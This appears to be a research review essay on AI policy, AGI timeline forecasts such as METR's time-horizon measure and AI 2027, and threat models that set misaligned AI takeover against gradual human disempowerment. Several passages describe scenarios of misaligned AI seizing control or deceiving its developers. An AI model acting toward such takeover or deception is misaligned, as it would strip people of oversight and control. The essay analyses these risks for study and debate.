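On 11 December, Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with listed laws would lose some of their broadband money. Officials would also draft a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

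The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump claimed might force models to give false answers. As passed in 2024, that law also let people appeal to a human, where feasible, against certain harmful decisions made with AI. Few American laws had come closer to protecting human involvement itself. The order also singles out laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and opponents of SB 53 could argue that it is such a law.

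Trump gave competition as the reason. The order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says its companies can win only if they are free from cumbersome regulation. This closely fits the January 2025 paper, which would lead one to expect a government to attack limits on AI because it fears that rivals will not adopt them. It is still only moderate evidence, because governments that oppose regulation for other reasons, such as ideology or lobbying, also tend to cite foreign rivals, and signing an order does not by itself remove the laws. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the order to face legal hurdles and thought its full effect uncertain.

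### Whether fading hopes favour this threat model

Racing also makes other disasters more likely. A company that is rushing has less time to find out whether its model is deceiving it, and a government that doesn't require safety tests will learn less about which models could help someone make a weapon.

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of gradual disempowerment is 20% without an international agreement and 5% with one. For takeover, the researcher's estimates are 30% and 10%. If the researcher's estimate of the chance of an agreement falls from 30% to 10%, the overall risk of disempowerment rises from 15.5% to 18.5%, and that of takeover rises from 24% to 28%. Ignoring any overlap, disempowerment's share of the combined risk goes from 39% to 40%. The researcher should be more worried, but has almost no reason to switch from one problem to the other.

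The share changes more if an agreement would help mainly against disempowerment. It might, because one company could in principle solve alignment and give the method away, while no company could end competition by itself. But even if an agreement left the chance of takeover at 30%, the share would rise only from 34% to 38%.

A slowdown designed to prevent an AI takeover might leave much of the problem of gradual disempowerment in place. Rodriguez and Cox introduce an 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2026, about Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. People would spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible, which should help against disempowerment. But only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the other 92% to have lost most of their economic leverage, even if the slowdown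 went as planned.

Some of those most worried about disempowerment also fear regulation. Duvenaud expected governments to fight over the instructions and principles that companies give their models, and eventually to write them into law. A politician could win votes by promising an instruction that puts a favoured group first. He cited Trump's recent order against "woke AI" as a sign that people already saw this as a cultural battleground. He was very worried about biological weapons, but thought governments would use them to justify far more control over AI than the danger required, and said this was probably one reason his estimate of doom was high. He would lower it substantially if everyone could have an open model that served its user and refused only to help with things like terrorism and power grabs. On this view, a government that leaves AI companies alone makes disempowerment through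 state control of AI less likely, but makes another route to disempowerment more likely.

### Whether politics changed anyone's priorities

The January paper can't have been a response to the new policy. Kulveit and colleagues published it eight days after Trump revoked Biden's order and two weeks before Vance spoke in Paris, so they must have written nearly all of it earlier. They could have anticipated the policy change from the November 2024 election result, but their argument assumes that states compete, and Andrew Critch had made a similar argument in 2021, when Biden was president.

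Policy could still have affected readers, most plausibly between February and July 2025. If it did, we would expect some of them to have said so, but few seem to have. The closest example is the commenter on David Krueger's post who had given up on slowing the race and turned to how AI policies distribute power, as we would expect from someone losing hope in a slowdown.

Duvenaud gave a political reason for his own interest, but it was older and more general, and didn't depend on who was president. He used to ask people at AI companies what the world would look like once they had built aligned AGI. It seemed obvious to him that the government would demand a version that never refused its orders, and that the companies would end up aligning AI to the government whether they liked it or not.

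He also did not see the failure of ordinary safety policy as a reason to leave that field. He told 80,000 Hours that research on sudden loss of control was still "massively underinvested in", and that aligning a whole civilisation was even more neglected but much harder to make progress on.

### From the June 2026 order to Britain's compact

By the middle of 2026 the US government was intervening in the release of AI models. In June, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare,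 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

These events count against the idea that governments can no longer stop AI companies. An administration committed to winning the AI race took a leading American company's best products off the market for 19 days. But it used this power on two models, not on the handover of work to AI in general, and with little public oversight. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework operated. Secret control over who may use the strongest AI gives more reason to worry about power concentration than about everyone losing control.

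Trump's remarks on AI risk varied that autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced a task force on the subject, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he was treating the danger as something to manage. He told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

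Britain made the most direct attempt to revive coordination. In his 30 November speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

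Human oversight is closer to the January paper's concerns than anything in the Paris declaration. Whether it would help depends on how closely people would have to check what they approve. The independent checks could matter more, since a country is more likely to keep its limits if it can find out whether others are keeping theirs. Burnham would also need US cooperation. Eleven days before Burnham's speech, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

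## Forecasts of AGI and the turn to planning for life after it

In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for the AI action plan, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he knew of no other AI company with an official forecast. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

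Greenblatt gave Anthropic's date about a 6% chance of being right, though he thought AI of this kind was more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Dario Amodei had also expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but even Anthropic didn't reach that figure until about a year later.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

On 19 March 2025, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which proposed rating AI agents by how long a person would take to do the tasks the agents can complete. This measure became central to these arguments.

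Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how this works. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking the right file from a list of four, takes a few seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

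$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. So an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, although it may finish them in minutes.

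GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers added in a revised version of the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. At that rate, it would reach a month of working time (167 hours) in late 2028, after about six and a half more doublings. The paper's central estimate is later, in mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the long-run trend.

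The trend then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

A long horizon is still a poor guide to whether AI can replace an employee. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the horizons were four to six times shorter, or about 20 to 30 minutes for o3. The people METR timed were also new to each project. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and produce work that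 a computer can't score.

The doublings may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By November 2026 many of METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this weakness lasts, companies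 will have a reason to keep people for decisions that require judgement, even after they give AI most of the work that a computer can check.

### *AI 2027* and the dates that moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of the year, with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others on 3 April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than any human expert, by the end of that year. In the "race" ending, misaligned AI seizes control and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, developers get their AI under control, and a small committee holds enormous power.

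In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team had tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large questions, including whether AI would be misaligned, and then had to invent details. They gave the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The title caused confusion because 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, AGI could still be more likely to arrive after 2028 than before it. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and exaggerated how far the authors had moved. In response, Lifland listed the medians in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

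| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men pushed their forecasts back by about three years between the start of 2025 and November. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections in the team's model and to "downlift", which apparently refers to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. Their colleague Nikola Jurkovic also pushed his forecast back that year, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*.

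Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts changed direction again in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their story, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected.

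A much bigger change followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by that date. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

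They define AI researchers as superhuman, roughly, when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without the AI ones. This is also a good test of whether people have lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, because threatening to resign gives researchers little power over an employer that would rather keep the AI. A company could reach this point while the rest of the economy still needed human workers.

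### Why the dates are hard to compare

In the February 2026 summit survey, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

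| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
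| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's date depends on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and named 2050 on the assumption that this happened. To get a date by which the chance is 50% overall, one needs the year by which 62.5% of the AGI scenarios have occurred, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put half of those scenarios before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065, so that year is in the late 2050s. (Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, so this is only approximate.)

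The definitions explain at most part of the gap. The summit's definition includes physical work such as building and hairdressing, which several attendees said had pushed their dates later. The panel's definition excludes physical work, yet the panel still gave a much later date. Its requirement that AI succeed in every occupation may explain some of the difference, but the choice of respondents probably matters more. People who expect AGI in 2060 have less reason to spend their careers on AI risk, so few of them attend such a summit.

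The experts had long been more cautious than the companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts have been too cautious on at least one measure. They expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Greenblatt made the same mistake in 2025, when he expected about three hours by the end of 2026.

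None of these milestones quite matches what matters for gradual disempowerment. An AI that costs five times as much as an accountant meets the panel's definition, but few firms would replace their accountants with it. The summit's definition requires AI to be cheaper than people, but the survey was about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. People could also lose a lot of influence well before either date, since AI can take over many decisions without being able to do 90% of jobs.

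### What short timelines do to threat models

If AGI is five years away rather than 40, economists can't leave the question of how people will live without wages to the next generation. Short timelines therefore made life after AGI a practical subject, but they also left less time for gradual change.

The second effect depends mostly on how quickly AI improves after AGI arrives. Suppose that in each year between AGI and superintelligence there is a 2% chance that people permanently lose their influence through ordinary delegation. Suppose also that superintelligence, when it comes, has a 20% chance of taking over. If the gap lasts one year, gradual disempowerment makes up 9% of the combined risk. If it lasts 15 years, the chance of gradual disempowerment is

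$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 0.26$$

and its share of the combined risk is 64%. The calculation leaves out gradual disempowerment after superintelligence, which could still happen if the superintelligence is aligned and could then go much faster. It therefore understates the danger in the one-year case, but a takeover would still get the first chance to happen.

AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings at Anthropic strongly persuaded him that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which speeds up progress and produces still better AI. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop, even if researchers had unlimited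 AI assistants. The case for planning against gradual disempowerment now is strongest if AGI arrives early and this loop turns out to be weak.

The summit survey fits this reasoning. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. They may have thought that alignment research was urgent if there was little time to do it, and that other problems deserved a larger share of resources if there was more time. The difference doesn't seem to come mainly from how worried they were in general. People with earlier dates gave higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

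If that is right, a belief that AGI was imminent can't by itself explain why people turned from takeover to gradual disempowerment, because it would have pushed them the other way. The turn fits better with the move to later forecasts in 2025. A researcher whose forecast moved from 2027 to 2030 still had good reason to plan for life after AGI, and now expected institutions to have more time to drift. But the survey had no category for gradual disempowerment, so those who wanted less work on misaligned takeover may have preferred to fund something other than work on gradual disempowerment.

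Lifland's dates also suggest that the practical question arose before 2025. His forecast moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2032 in December 2024, the month before the disempowerment paper came out. Two of the main texts on life after AGI appeared at the end of that period, before *AI 2027* or METR's measure. The groups were in contact, however, and David Duvenaud gave METR substantial comments on its paper. One forecaster's record can't show what everyone in the field believed, but it makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 a more likely cause than any event in 2025.

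The changes of November 2026 should push attention back towards takeover. The most striking forecast in Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, is from Paul Christiano, whose 2019 account of slow failure is the best known. He now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If the summit's organisers repeated their survey today, many respondents would probably have moved into the group with short timelines, and we should expect more support for work on misaligned takeover than in February.

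### Capital after AGI

Rudolf Laine posted *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* in December 2024. He thought money would almost certainly still matter after AGI, though he had often heard people say otherwise. By capital he meant factories, data centres and software as well as the money that buys them. A founder today needs other people to build a company. If AI can do their jobs, the founder needs only capital, and people who have only their labour lose their main way of changing the world. Laine argued that AGI would make it harder to rise through business, science, politics, religion or military conquest.

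Many readers took this essay to be about inequality. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return. If one person's $10,000 and another's $10 million both grow a thousandfold, the first person becomes a multimillionaire but is still a thousand times poorer than the second.

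Laine later added a note saying his main point was instead that AI that replaces labour would give society less reason to care about people, while making those who already have power more effective and harder to remove. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of implicit alignment, and he reached it before their paper appeared.

But Laine feared that today's winners would become impossible to displace and society would stop changing, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that society will keep changing without anyone able to steer it. Which is more likely depends on whether owners stay in control of what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that humanity could live off an AI economy as shareholders, but argues that this would not happen by default under competition. Laine did not think the worst outcome was certain, pointing out that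 rivals sometimes cooperate and that a trivial fraction of such a rich economy might be enough to support everyone.

### *The Intelligence Curse*

Luke Drago and Laine developed the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They named it after the resource curse, the neglect of citizens seen in some states that live on oil revenue. A government that lives on AI revenue would likewise gain little from educating workers it no longer needs, even though GDP could keep rising.

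Research on the resource curse supports part of this analogy. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* traces the damage to rents, which are income from controlling a resource rather than producing something. Ambitious people compete for a share of the rents instead of starting businesses. Institutions that force officials to act impartially can limit the harm, but those in power shape institutions, and a government that benefits from weak ones has little reason to strengthen them.

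The analogy with oil states is weaker in other respects. An oil state still needs people to staff its offices and police its streets, while AI might do that work too, which would make the resource curse worse. Oil revenue also goes to the country where the oil is found, whereas AI profits may go mainly to the few countries with leading AI companies. Elsewhere, a government could lose its income tax revenue without gaining any AI revenue to replace it, leaving it poor as well as indifferent to its citizens.

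Drago and Laine summarise their remedies as "avert, diffuse, democratize". They want technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control of AI in the name of safety. They want ordinary people to own AI that makes them more productive, which would keep them economically useful for longer. They also want stronger democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power. In an early version of the argument, Drago expected society to be locked into its outcome only one to five years after the arrival of widely available AI that was better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people.

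Kulveit and colleagues would agree with the mechanism and most of the remedies. They would probably have least confidence in tools that make people more productive, because a person with an AI assistant keeps a job only while the person still adds something. Drago and Laine write mainly about powerful actors who stop needing everyone else, so their scenario is closer to power concentration. They do not make the harder claim that the powerful would lose control too. They also write much less about culture than Kulveit and colleagues do.

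By 2026 researchers were comparing specific ways to support people after AGI. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution. Schemes that rely on regular payments would still leave people dependent on the government, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

### Better futures

In August 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays mostly by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill argues that people concerned about the long term have concentrated on whether humanity survives and neglected how good the future will be if it does. The reasoning starts from a simple product, with *S* for the chance of survival and *V* for the value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best we could achieve:

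$$\text{expected value} = S \times V$$

If *S* is 80% and *V* is 10%, making survival certain would add 0.02, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. The conclusion depends heavily on the low figure for *V*. If *V* were also 80%, both improvements would add 0.16. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that a single serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could eliminate most of the future's value, and that AGI could make such mistakes permanent.

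Like the disempowerment paper, *Better Futures* argues that survival and aligned AI are not enough. But it is about how good the future is, and people could stay in charge and still make a bad one, while AI systems could in principle run a good one. Duvenaud doubts that human control and a good future can be separated in practice. He told Wiblin that it would be very strange if humanity accidentally lost power and still got a future that people would have endorsed. He expects competition to favour beings that want growth for its own sake, so he would keep people in control and let them decide what is worth creating. Wiblin objected that a world people did not choose might still be good if some things are valuable whatever people think, or if AI systems have experiences and preferences of their own.

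Duvenaud imagines a small group of people living in luxury on an acre of land, long after they have stopped contributing to the economy. The government comes to consider them criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that it considers more deserving. Duvenaud uses the example to show how disempowered people might finally lose their homes. Someone who cares only about the total value of the future would have to ask whether the government was right about the virtual beings before judging the outcome.
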